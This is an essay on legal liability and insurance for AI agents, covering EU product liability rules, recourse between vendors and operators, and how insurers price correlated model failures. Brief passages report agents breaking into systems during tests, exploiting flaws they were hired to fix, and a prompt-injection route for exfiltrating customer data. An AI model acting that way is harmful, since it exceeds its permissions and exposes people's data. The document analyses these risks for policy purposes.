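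Suppose Alice's assistant also controls her oven, and a fault in its model starts a fire that injures a neighbour. The neighbour can claim full compensation from Company Y, which is liable for defective components it chose to build in. If the model was defective and made the agent defective, she can claim full compensation from the model developer instead. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes her. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Whoever pays can then try to recover the money from the others.

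The victim has to prove a defect, which could be difficult in an AI system. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

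Company Y may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. But the European Union's explanatory recitals weigh against that defence for agents, because they state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product causes. Courts will have to reconcile the two. It would be odd if a company could sell an agent on its ability to find its own way to do things, then escape liability because nobody could predict what it would do.

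In Alice's case, however, probably nobody could claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Only natural persons can claim, so the cloud company gets nothing. The twenty people can't claim either, because the money they lost to thieves is purely financial loss and the exposure of their documents is a breach of privacy, and the directive covers neither. If the agent had instead erased somebody's private photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them.

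The customer whose bank details leaked in the refund agent example is in the same position. In the EU she would do better under data-protection law, which the directive leaves intact. She can claim from the shop, and a company that pays her in full can recover from others involved in handling the same data. But the shop can avoid liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the leak.

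ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The bank's position is understandable, because it can't tell whether an agent with a valid password is doing what the customer wanted. But the customer then pays first, and she bears the loss in the end unless she can recover the money from the agent's maker.

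Some countries may also implement the directive late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet submitted an implementing bill to parliament. A victim ordinarily can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so in Austria she would need the implementing law.

The EU isn't close to adopting a broader law on AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules to replace the draft directive the Commission had withdrawn. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her reply doesn't address compensation, because the Act gives victims no right to sue.

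A first-payer law for agents would have to cover some purely financial loss, or it would miss much of the harm that agents do. Covering all of it could ruin an operator, since an hour's downtime at a cloud company can make thousands of businesses lose sales. The law could reasonably start with money taken directly from individuals, up to a fixed sum per person. The twenty victims would then get their $3,000, and the cloud company would have to sue in the ordinary way.

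### A repair that costs €40,000

After the victim is paid, recourse affects whether others suffer the same harm. Suppose a fault in a base model gives each of 1,000 operators a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €100,000 claim. The expected harm is €100 per operator, or €100,000 in total. The vendor can remove the fault for €40,000, so the repair would save a net €60,000.

The operators pay the victims, so the vendor will count only the losses they recover from it through recourse. If they recover a share *s*, the repair saves the vendor *s* × €100,000. The vendor will make the repair unprompted only if this saving exceeds the repair's €40,000 cost, so *s* must be greater than 0.4.

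| Share returned to the vendor | What the vendor saves by repairing | Does it repair unprompted? | Expected loss left with each operator if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | No | €100 |
| 0.25 | €25,000 | No | €75 |
| 0.5 | €50,000 | Yes | €50 |
| 1 | €100,000 | Yes | €0 |

A contract can easily make the share low. Software suppliers commonly cap what they owe a customer, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the vendor caps its indemnity at €25,000 per claim, *s* can't exceed 0.25, even if every operator proves that the model was entirely to blame. Without a cap, *s* would still be 0.25 if operators proved their case half the time and courts then held the vendor liable for half the loss.

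At 0.25, the vendor would need another €15,000 to justify the repair. The operators still bear €75,000 of expected losses, so together they would gain €60,000 by paying the missing €15,000 (€15 each). But a single operator would save only €75 from the repair, so it won't pay the €15,000 alone. More than 200 would have to contribute for the group to save more than it spent, and each would be tempted to let others pay, because the corrected model would protect everyone.

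Somebody therefore has to organise the operators. The vendor could charge each of them €20 more for the corrected model, if they believed that the fault was real and that the repair worked. A trade association could collect the money, and so could a company that acts as operator for hundreds of small integrators. An insurer that covered many of the operators would have its own reason to step in. A regulator could order the repair, but it would first have to learn about the fault and the €40,000 repair.

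Returning every loss to the vendor wouldn't be ideal either. Suppose each operator could block the same harm with a €10 check in its own code. The checks would cost €10,000 across all 1,000 operators, a quarter of the price of the vendor's repair. An operator that bears €75 of expected loss will spend €10 to avoid it, but one that can pass the whole loss to the vendor has no financial reason to do so. Recourse should therefore depend on what each company could have done about the fault.

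The Product Liability Directive does little about caps on recourse. It prevents companies from limiting their liability to the injured person but leaves recourse between companies to national law. It also allows a company that builds a small business's software into its product to waive, by contract, recourse against that business if the software is defective. A small business is broadly one with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover of no more than €10 million. The refund agent's fine-tuner might well qualify. A waiver protects a small firm from a claim that could close it, but it also reduces *s* to zero for the one company that can retrain the fine-tune.

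### An operator that can't pay

The example assumes that every operator can pay a €100,000 claim. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when the person who causes harm can't pay for it. People with few assets have little reason to prevent losses larger than those assets, because a court can't make them pay more than they have. This also gives them too little reason to buy liability insurance.

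Suppose the refund agent's integrator has only €20,000. Claims for €20,000 and €100,000 would both bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. If the chance of a €100,000 claim is one in a thousand, the integrator's expected loss is €20, while the expected harm is €100. A €50 precaution that removed the risk entirely would prevent twice as much expected harm as it costs, but it would leave the integrator €30 worse off on average.

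A poor operator can also protect the richer companies behind it from having to pay. Recourse usually covers only what the first payer has paid. If the integrator pays €20,000 and goes out of business, nobody may be left to pursue the vendor for the other €80,000. In the repair example, if all 1,000 operators were this poor, the vendor could expect at most €20,000 in recourse claims and would not fix the fault, even without a cap in its contracts.

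Some large companies might deliberately choose an accountable operator with little money. A model developer could set up a subsidiary with €50,000, name it as the operator and have it sell the agents. The public register would list a real company, but most of the group's money would be held elsewhere. Victims ordinarily can't claim a parent company's money just because it owns the subsidiary, and courts make exceptions only in unusual cases.

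In Alice's case, if Company Y has $100,000 to meet claims of $260,000 and divides it among the victims in proportion to their claims, a person who lost $3,000 would recover about $1,150. The EU's product liability directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money. A levy on model vendors could fund a similar scheme for agents, but a flat levy would charge careful and careless vendors the same.

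### A name to blame

Critics of naming one responsible party worry more that others will use it to avoid responsibility than that it will be unable to pay. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, raises this concern about the robotaxi industry. His paper *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* argues that the industry has promoted state laws that make vehicle owners, fleet operators or even the computer responsible for what the driving software does, which lets the manufacturer that wrote the software escape responsibility.

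Koopman's main example is a remote worker who tells a stopped robotaxi that a red light is green. If the company calls her a driver, a victim can sue over her negligence. If it calls her an "assistant" and says the software makes every driving decision, the victim may have to show that the product was defective, which is slower and more expensive. The car and the worker's job are the same in both cases. A similar incident occurred in January 2024, when a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command.

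A model developer could use an accountable operator in the same way. If the refund agent leaked bank details, the developer could point to the register and say the integrator had agreed to answer for everything. The integrator would take the complaints, the bad publicity and the cost, even if the developer had known about the fault for months.

This objection is decisive against nuclear-style channelling, under which the developer's reply would be legally correct. It is much weaker if the victim can still sue the others and the operator can recover money from them. The operator then pays first, but registering it doesn't shield anyone else from liability.

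Three safeguards would help to keep it that way. The first is **minimum capital**. An operator should be able to pay the claims its agents could plausibly cause, from its own funds, a guarantee from its parent company or insurance, if an insurer will sell it a policy. The amount required should rise with the number of agents and what they can do. A flat €50,000 would be too much for an operator running one shop's agent with a €100 refund limit, and too little for one running agents in ten thousand shops.

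**Uncapped recourse** would prevent a vendor from using its contract to return most of the cost to the operator, but its drawbacks resemble those of strict liability for AI companies in general. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to cover every integrator's losses might sell its own refund agent and stop supplying competitors. A narrower rule would lift the cap only for faults that the vendor knew about, or should have found, and failed to deal with. This rule would apply to the €40,000 repair. It includes faults the vendor should have found because a vendor could otherwise avoid liability by not looking for them.

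**Direct claims against vendors** would let a victim sue vendors when the operator can't pay. They would also make a subsidiary with few assets much less useful to a model developer, since the victim could sue the developer over its own model. But product claims are expensive, as Koopman points out, so the victim would need help with evidence, such as the EU's directive provides.

A stronger version would make the vendor pay whatever the operator couldn't, even if the model wasn't at fault. Vendors would then have good reason to check their customers' finances before renting them a model. As a general rule, this liability seems too harsh, because a vendor would be paying for a shop's careless settings or another company's faulty tool. It would be fairer where the vendor owns the operator, or kept supplying a company it knew had too little capital. A developer that gives its model away has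 no customer list to check, so victims would have to rely on the capital requirement in that case.

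## Whether insurers can price the operator's risk

An integrator with €20,000 in the bank can pay for a €500,000 leak if it has insurance. Few small integrators could set aside that much money, so a law requiring operators to prove they can pay would rely heavily on insurers. Insurers will sell the cover only at a price that protects them in a bad year, and integrators must be able to afford it.

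### What goes into a premium

The insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by the average claim. If an operator has a 2% chance each year of causing a €500,000 loss, its expected loss is €10,000 a year. The insurer then adds its expenses, such as the broker's commission and the wages of staff who inspect agents and handle claims. It also adds a charge for uncertainty, because some years will be much worse than average and it must hold reserves for them.

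An insurer that knows the 2% claim rate can easily calculate the expected loss, but it first has to estimate that rate. Suppose it covers 1,000 similar operators for a year and receives 20 claims. Even if the claims are unrelated, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the expected loss between roughly €6,000 and €15,000. More years of records would narrow the range, provided the agents stayed much the same.

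### A mile of driving and a morning of refunds

To compare policyholders, an insurer needs an exposure unit, something it can count to measure how much risk it covers. For self-driving cars, miles driven are a good unit. In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer that insures other insurers, published a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver.

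| | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo employees helped write the study, but the human figures came from a very large set of ordinary motor claims. Waymo had only two injury claims, and luck could have kept that number low. Even if its true average over that distance were seven, it would be about a quarter of the human figure.

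The comparison works because one mile of city driving is fairly similar to another, and because a collision usually leaves someone wanting to file a claim. It misses dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. For example, if a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the comparison includes the miles driven but no claim.

An agent has no obvious equivalent of a mile. For the refund agent, an insurer could count several things:

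| Exposure unit | Why an insurer might use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator's revenue | The accounts show it | How much work the agent does |
| Calls to the base model | The model vendor already meters them | A long, harmless reply can take more calls than deleting a database |
| Complaints handled | Closest to a mile | Complaints about kettles and complaints about jewellery carry different risks |
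| Money the agent may pay out | Tracks the largest wrong refund | Leaked bank details |

The number of complaints handled seems the best basis for the premium, with a higher rate for agents that can issue larger refunds or read more customer records. If the integrator serves 300 shops and each receives thirty complaints a day, the agent handles about 3.3 million a year. An expected annual loss of €10,000 then comes to about 0.3 cents per complaint. This unit wouldn't work for a coding agent, so insurers would need a different one for each kind of work.

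Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also recommend that insurers charge by use as well as by revenue or headcount. Several of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. They all have something to gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

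AIUC's analysis illustrates why it matters whether an insurer charges by use or by customer. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and its index of use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. An insurer that charged by use could have cut its rate. One that charged each customer a fixed fee would have faced about four times as many incidents, because use had grown about twentyfold. Trout and colleagues admit that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The indexes also combine very different events, and the worst losses seem to be getting larger.

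### A thousand operators and one model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 2% chance of a €500,000 loss in a given year. It expects to pay €10 million a year. The standard deviation measures how far losses typically stray from their average. For one operator, it is €500,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or €70,000.

If the losses are independent, high losses at some operators are mostly offset by low losses at others. The standard deviation of the total loss therefore grows only with the square root of the number of operators, to €70,000 × √1,000, or about €2.2 million.

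Operators that rent the same base model may suffer losses together. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means their losses are unrelated and 1 means they all lose together. At a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of operators, the standard deviation of their total losses becomes €70,000 × √(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × 0.1), or about €22.2 million. It is this large because the effect of even a weak correlation adds up across 499,500 pairs.

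If the insurer charges half a standard deviation for uncertainty and divides it equally, the premiums before expenses are as follows:

| Correlation between operators | Standard deviation of the portfolio | Premium per operator before expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €2.2 million | €11,100 |
| 0.01 | €7.3 million | €13,700 |
| 0.1 | €22.2 million | €21,100 |
| 0.3 | €38.4 million | €29,200 |

If expenses make up a quarter of the final premium, the operator pays about €14,800 when losses are independent and €28,200 when their correlation is 0.1, even though its own agent is equally safe in both cases.

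Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by signing up more customers, but that barely works here because operators' losses are correlated. Expanding the pool to 10,000 operators would cut the uncertainty charge per operator from about €1,100 to €350 if losses were independent, but only from €11,118 to €11,073 if they had a correlation of 0.1.

A correlation of 0.1 could arise if a serious fault appeared in the shared model about once in fifty years. Each operator's chance of a loss would be about 1.4% in an ordinary year and about 33% in the year of the fault. In that year, about 330 operators would claim €165 million, against premiums of €21 million. The insurer would need another €144 million, which would take about ten ordinary years to save even if it had no expenses.

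Past claims could easily mislead an insurer. If it had ten years of records, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them covered a bad year. The insurer would then estimate the risk at 1.4% and set its premiums too low.

Nobody knows how correlated the losses are. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents showed similar dependence. Operators that share a supplier won't necessarily have losses at the same time, since each vendor offers several models and a fault may affect only certain tasks. But vendors sometimes change a model's behaviour for everyone at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update about a week later, after users found it sycophantic. A similar change to the refund agent's model might lead the agent to accept any customer's claim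 about a broken kettle.

Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another vendor. This helps if the main model stops working, but much less if the main model keeps running and gives bad answers, because the integrator may not know that it needs the backup.

Operators also share risks outside the model. They may use the same cloud provider or payment tool, and one court ruling could make them all liable for a kind of harm that courts had previously excluded. The insurer Chubb warns in a guide for corporate customers that AI may make losses more correlated.

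Insurers may be able to cover a moderate loss that hits many operators at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a single AI loss of $400 million or $500 million, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. If all 1,000 operators had their losses in the same year, the total would be €500 million. Kalinich was more worried about a mistake by an AI provider that affects many customers together. With 100,000 operators, the worst case would be €50 billion.

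### Pricing an agent from its records

An insurer might learn more from an agent's detailed logs than from a questionnaire about the company that runs it. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a way to use those logs to set prices. They price an "episode", which is one task for one customer and the record of what the agent did.

The method has three stages:

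1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. It scores the action on whether anyone can reverse it, how much it could damage, how uncertain its effects are, how late it comes in the task and how clearly it caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data adds nothing.
3. It combines the scores with the value of what the customer has at stake and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim.

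The €500,000 loss illustrates the last stage. Suppose the operator bears the first €50,000 and the insurer pays at most €300,000. The remaining €450,000 exceeds that limit, so the insurer pays €300,000. With a 2% chance of a loss and a 10% reduction because the log may not prove that the agent caused it, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × €300,000, or €5,400. The premium also includes a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

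Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. The average error was about $17,700 per episode with one flat price and $569 with prices based on the records. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharged some financial businesses by as much as $55,000. In a further simulation, the low-risk customers dropped their cover, which left a riskier group and pushed the flat price up.

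They also used 1,000 real records from coding agents and assigned each to one of four types of customer. They set the prices using three of the types, then tested them on the fourth.

| Customer type left out | Records | Average error, flat price | Average error, price from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
| Read-only work | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
| Support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |
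| Financial | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |

The method was never compared with claims an insurer had paid, so these errors are much less impressive than they look. No suitable claims history exists yet, so Xu and colleagues calculated the "correct" losses from their own rules and from estimates based on public incidents. Those rules derive each loss from the same record that the price follows, so the two will naturally be close. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable, but Xu and colleagues say that the audit doesn't validate the size of the losses. They present the results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

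The score for dangerous behaviour is also a weak predictor of whether an agent fails. On 5,000 coding records, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model trained on the raw sequence of actions did slightly better, at 68%, but its predictions would be harder to explain to a customer who disputed the premium.

Better prices left the worst losses unchanged, because a premium only determines who pays for them. But when Xu and colleagues used the records to decide which actions a person should review, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, and reviewers checked only 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI models achieved the same protection but sent 51.3% of episodes for review.

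An insurer could offer a lower premium for the refund agent if the integrator held back any email that draws on two customers' records. The insurer would base the premium on past complaints and use the live log to stop dangerous actions. Past complaints would be a less reliable guide after a change of base model, so the integrator would have to rerun a sample of them on the new model before the insurer could rely on the old price.

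Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, such as the refund agent. This excludes Alice's personal assistant, which can book a class one day and hack a server to book one the next, because an insurer would have no similar past tasks to compare.

Detailed records don't solve the problem of shared faults either. Xu and colleagues prove that if a common failure sometimes hits every policyholder, adding more policyholders can't reduce the variation in the average loss below a certain level. This is why the premium in the earlier example hardly fell with 10,000 operators. In their simulations, accurate prices without a sufficient charge for bad years usually failed to cover the insurer's claims and costs. A large charge raised the share of cases in which premiums were enough from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

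### Testing before the claims arrive

Trout and colleagues think insurers can't wait for a long claims history. The length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims involve agents that have since been replaced. They propose using test results instead, much as cyber insurers look at the results of attempts to break into a customer's network. Insurers would retest agents during the policy and change prices as the results changed.

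The best precedent for pricing this risk is nuclear power. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers were setting fairly accurate prices despite having very few accidents to study, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. American anaesthesia is another precedent. Malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted these had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and training may explain part of the improvement.

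Testing should work reasonably well for the refund agent. An insurer could run 10,000 old complaints through it and count the wrong refunds and leaked records. The insurer would still have to estimate the cost of a leak, and the test would miss any fault that appears only with an unusual combination of customer and tool. A nuclear inspector also has an advantage over an agent's tester, because a supplier can replace the agent's model overnight without warning, which doesn't happen with a reactor's core.

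The report also calls for insurers to share data on incidents. Each insurer would prefer to keep its own data and use everyone else's, so Trout and colleagues expect governments will have to require disclosure of severe incidents. That seems right. A small insurer with fifty operators might see one claim a year and learn almost nothing from it.

Some in the industry regard the report's warnings as overblown and part of an effort to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The suspicion is reasonable. AIUC estimates that better insurance could add about $200 billion to American economic output over ten years, but it got that figure by adjusting one input to an International Monetary Fund forecast without having the full model. The argument about shared suppliers doesn't depend on that estimate, and if anything it is inconvenient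 for a company that wants to sell cover for agents.

### What insurers sell and what they refuse

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" cover, older policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to Trout and colleagues. An integrator with such a policy may be covered for a leak, but it won't know until it files a claim, and the insurer hasn't charged for the risk.

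Insurers have begun to respond to the uncertainty by excluding AI risks from their policies. A standard form introduced in January lets American insurers exclude injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Insurance Business. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, S&P Global reports. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP provides insurers with evidence about AI risks, thinks that insurers are adding AI exclusions faster than AI cover and that many customers haven't noticed (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in the issue, but it is still sensible for any integrator to check its renewal notice for new exclusions.

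Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August, reported that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it would still pay if an AI event led to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers were discussing exclusions for a model failure that affects many companies at once, and for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

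Those are two of the risks an accountable operator most needs to cover. The leak between customers with the same name involved no hacker, stolen password or broken part. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cases without a conventional attacker are harder for cyber policies.

The gap has created a market for dedicated policies. Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker sell standalone AI liability cover, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Other insurers, including CFC, have added AI to existing policies for technology and professional businesses.

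*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps what these policies appear to cover. It checks 55 ways AI can cause a loss against 26 items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

Leung and colleagues found that insurers specialise by type of failure. Munich Re's public material concentrates on models that perform worse over time, Armilla's on false answers and wider AI liability, and Coalition's on deepfakes. An integrator that buys the wrong specialist policy could therefore have "AI insurance" and still lack cover for a leak. Their map of cover probably makes it look broader than it is, because they did not have most of the contracts and counted a risk as covered if the insurer named it in its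 advertising.

Leung and colleagues consider a few risks unsuitable for ordinary insurance at present. One is an agent that can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send messages outside the company. An attacker can hide instructions in that material and have the agent send the private data out. The refund agent fits this description because it reads order records, takes emails from anybody and replies to them. Leung and colleagues recommend better controls before insurance, which for the integrator could mean code that allows replies only to the address on the order.

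They regard dependence on a few base models as the only one of these problems that is new to insurers. Companies have always had to insure against mistakes, and insurers have never wanted to pay for deliberate fraud. But a failure in one base model could lead to claims at many insurers at once.

Dedicated policies limit what insurers pay. Trout and colleagues put typical limits in the tens of millions of dollars and say that policies may exclude large outages at model vendors. An outage exclusion would do little harm to the refund agent's customers, who would mostly have to wait for their money. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model vendors for now. That exclusion would be much worse for an accountable operator, which would be legally liable to victims for a fault in the base model but have no coverage for it.

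Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply. The insurer would have to show that the model caused the leak, rather than the fine-tune or the integrator's code, and even good diagnostic methods are often wrong. An operator could spend months arguing with its insurer after paying the victim.

### After the break-ins

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, which prompted insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley to review their policy wording. Cyber policies are usually written on the assumption that there is an attacker, often one who gets access without permission. Claims Journal describes a case that fits this assumption badly, in which a company gives an agent permission to enter its network and repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes private data.

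Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026) summarizes an October *Financial Times* report that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over agents that had gone out of control. Insurers and their lawyers were examining whether the insurers would have to pay if incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face led to lawsuits. They were also worried that claimants might sue executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and that insurers would have to pay under directors' and officers' policies.

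That insurance protects the people who run a company, so it would be a poor substitute for operator cover. A victim seeking compensation for what the agent did would have to build a case against an executive. Still, the report suggests that insurers now see these claims as a real cost rather than a remote possibility.

### One policy for each agent

Naming an accountable operator would remove some duplicate insurance. Suppose a victim of the refund agent could sue the model vendor, the fine-tuner, the integrator or the shop, and nobody knows which one a court would blame. The total expected loss is €10,000, but if each company's insurer assumes a 50% chance that its customer will have to pay the whole €500,000 after a loss, each charges €5,000 to cover it. Together they charge €20,000, plus each insurer's expenses.

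With a named operator, one insurer charges for the full €10,000 and needs to inspect the agent only once. It also knows which company will receive the claim, so it can set aside money without predicting how a court will divide the blame. Paying early should also reduce legal fees.

The saving would be smaller in practice, because the other companies will want some insurance of their own if victims can still sue them and the operator has recourse against them. Channelling every claim to the operator, as nuclear law does, would remove the duplication, but some duplicate cover is worth paying for to keep pressure on vendors to repair their models.

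Whether one operator concentrates risk depends on who takes the role. A law that names a thousand separate integrators as operators does not make them more likely to suffer a shared fault. But if a single company became the operator for all their agents, that one policyholder could face 330 claims in a bad year. A policy with a €10 million limit would run out after twenty claims. The insurer could require a limit for each agent and a larger one for the whole company, and check how many of the agents share a model.

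A larger operator would also give the insurer better information. Five refunds that went wrong at five small integrators may look like isolated mistakes, but the insurer might find a common fault if all five were in one company's records.

Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same vendors, tools and cloud companies. The public register could help if each entry named the agent's base model and version. An insurer could then count how many of its policies rely on one model before selling another policy, and charge less to operators that use a different model. This would give integrators a financial reason to choose different vendors from one another, which none of them has now because each considers only its own agent.

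### Making insurance compulsory

Compulsory insurance would keep low-risk operators from dropping out of the insurance pool and would protect victims of companies that would otherwise go uninsured to save money. It works fairly well for cars, but its success for AI agents would depend on three details of the law.

Premiums should vary with risk. If the law required every operator to pay the same premium, the operator of a shop's refund agent would have to subsidise the operator of an agent that trades shares. Insurers should be free to charge operators less if their agents have low refund limits and tested safeguards.

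The amount of cover should also vary. The Minnesota robotaxi bill's $10 million minimum makes sense for a vehicle that can kill several people, but it would be excessive for an agent that issues refunds for kettles and can read only one shop's orders.

The hardest detail to settle is what the insurer may exclude. A compulsory policy that excluded faults in the base model would satisfy the law but leave victims of those faults unpaid. Lawmakers could make the insurer pay the victim anyway and then recover the money from the vendor, much as British law does for self-driving cars. But the insurer would then have to take on the correlated risk it was trying to avoid, and it might leave the market. Operators that couldn't find a policy would have to stop, even if their agents were safe.

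Many US states make motor insurers share among themselves the drivers that none of them wants to cover. A similar rule could help an integrator with an unusual but harmless agent. It would not help if insurers refused all agents for the same reason.

### Who pays in the bad year

If insurers must cover shared faults, somebody has to supply the missing €144 million in the bad year. A cap on payouts would leave losses unpaid instead. If the policies treated all claims from one model fault as a single event and paid at most €50 million for it, the 330 victims would each receive about €152,000 for a loss of €500,000. The premium would fall because the victims would bear the uncertainty instead of the insurer. A cap is easier to defend if it reduces payments to businesses first and individuals are still paid in full.

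A reinsurer could cover all losses above €50 million. In the one-year-in-fifty example, it would pay about €115 million in the bad year, which averages €2.3 million a year, or €2,300 per operator. The insurer's expected loss and uncertainty charge would add about €10,900 per operator. The total would be about €13,200 before expenses, compared with €21,100 when the insurer keeps all the risk.

The reinsurer would charge more than its average cost, so the real saving would be smaller. But it also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unrelated to faults in language models. A reinsurer with billions in reserve would have a bad year if a thousand refund agents failed, but it would survive. Operators of this size can probably rely on private insurance once reinsurers have enough information to set a price.

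A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would be less useful if its members were all operators. They could inspect each other's agents and share incident reports, but a fault in a model they all used would affect them all at once. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for the developers of the most advanced models instead. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators formed an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by an industry mutual that rewarded safer plants with lower premiums. Model developers could understand each other's risks better than any outside insurer. But they are also direct competitors, so they may not want rivals examining their unreleased models, and a large loss would be shared among only a few members.

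Private insurance can cover only so much, however the industry organises it. Trout and colleagues expect it to offer some cover for disasters below about $50 billion and almost none above that. Global cyber insurance premiums totalled only about $15 billion last year, according to a Munich Re estimate in Claims Journal. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed in the filing that insurance hadn't fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

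For losses of that size, Trout and colleagues would rely on governments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. A government promise to step in, made before an AI disaster, might prevent a similar withdrawal.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a market with four private insurers and a backstop insurer. Language models made the decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 days. With insurance available, 84% of the firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% without it, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.3. The simulation provides little evidence on whether a backstop is a good idea, because Yuan and colleagues compared the whole insurance system with no insurance at all. They also ran the comparison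 only three times, and they held constant the two problems most likely to make a backstop expensive, which are the tendency of insured firms to take less care and of risky firms to buy more cover.

A government backstop is hard to justify for agents that issue refunds, because their operators face moderate losses that reinsurers can cover. It is easier to justify for agents that could disable a power grid, because no operator, vendor or insurer could pay for the damage. The government should charge developers for the backstop, with fees based on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. Free cover would leave taxpayers carrying the worst risks of the least careful developers.
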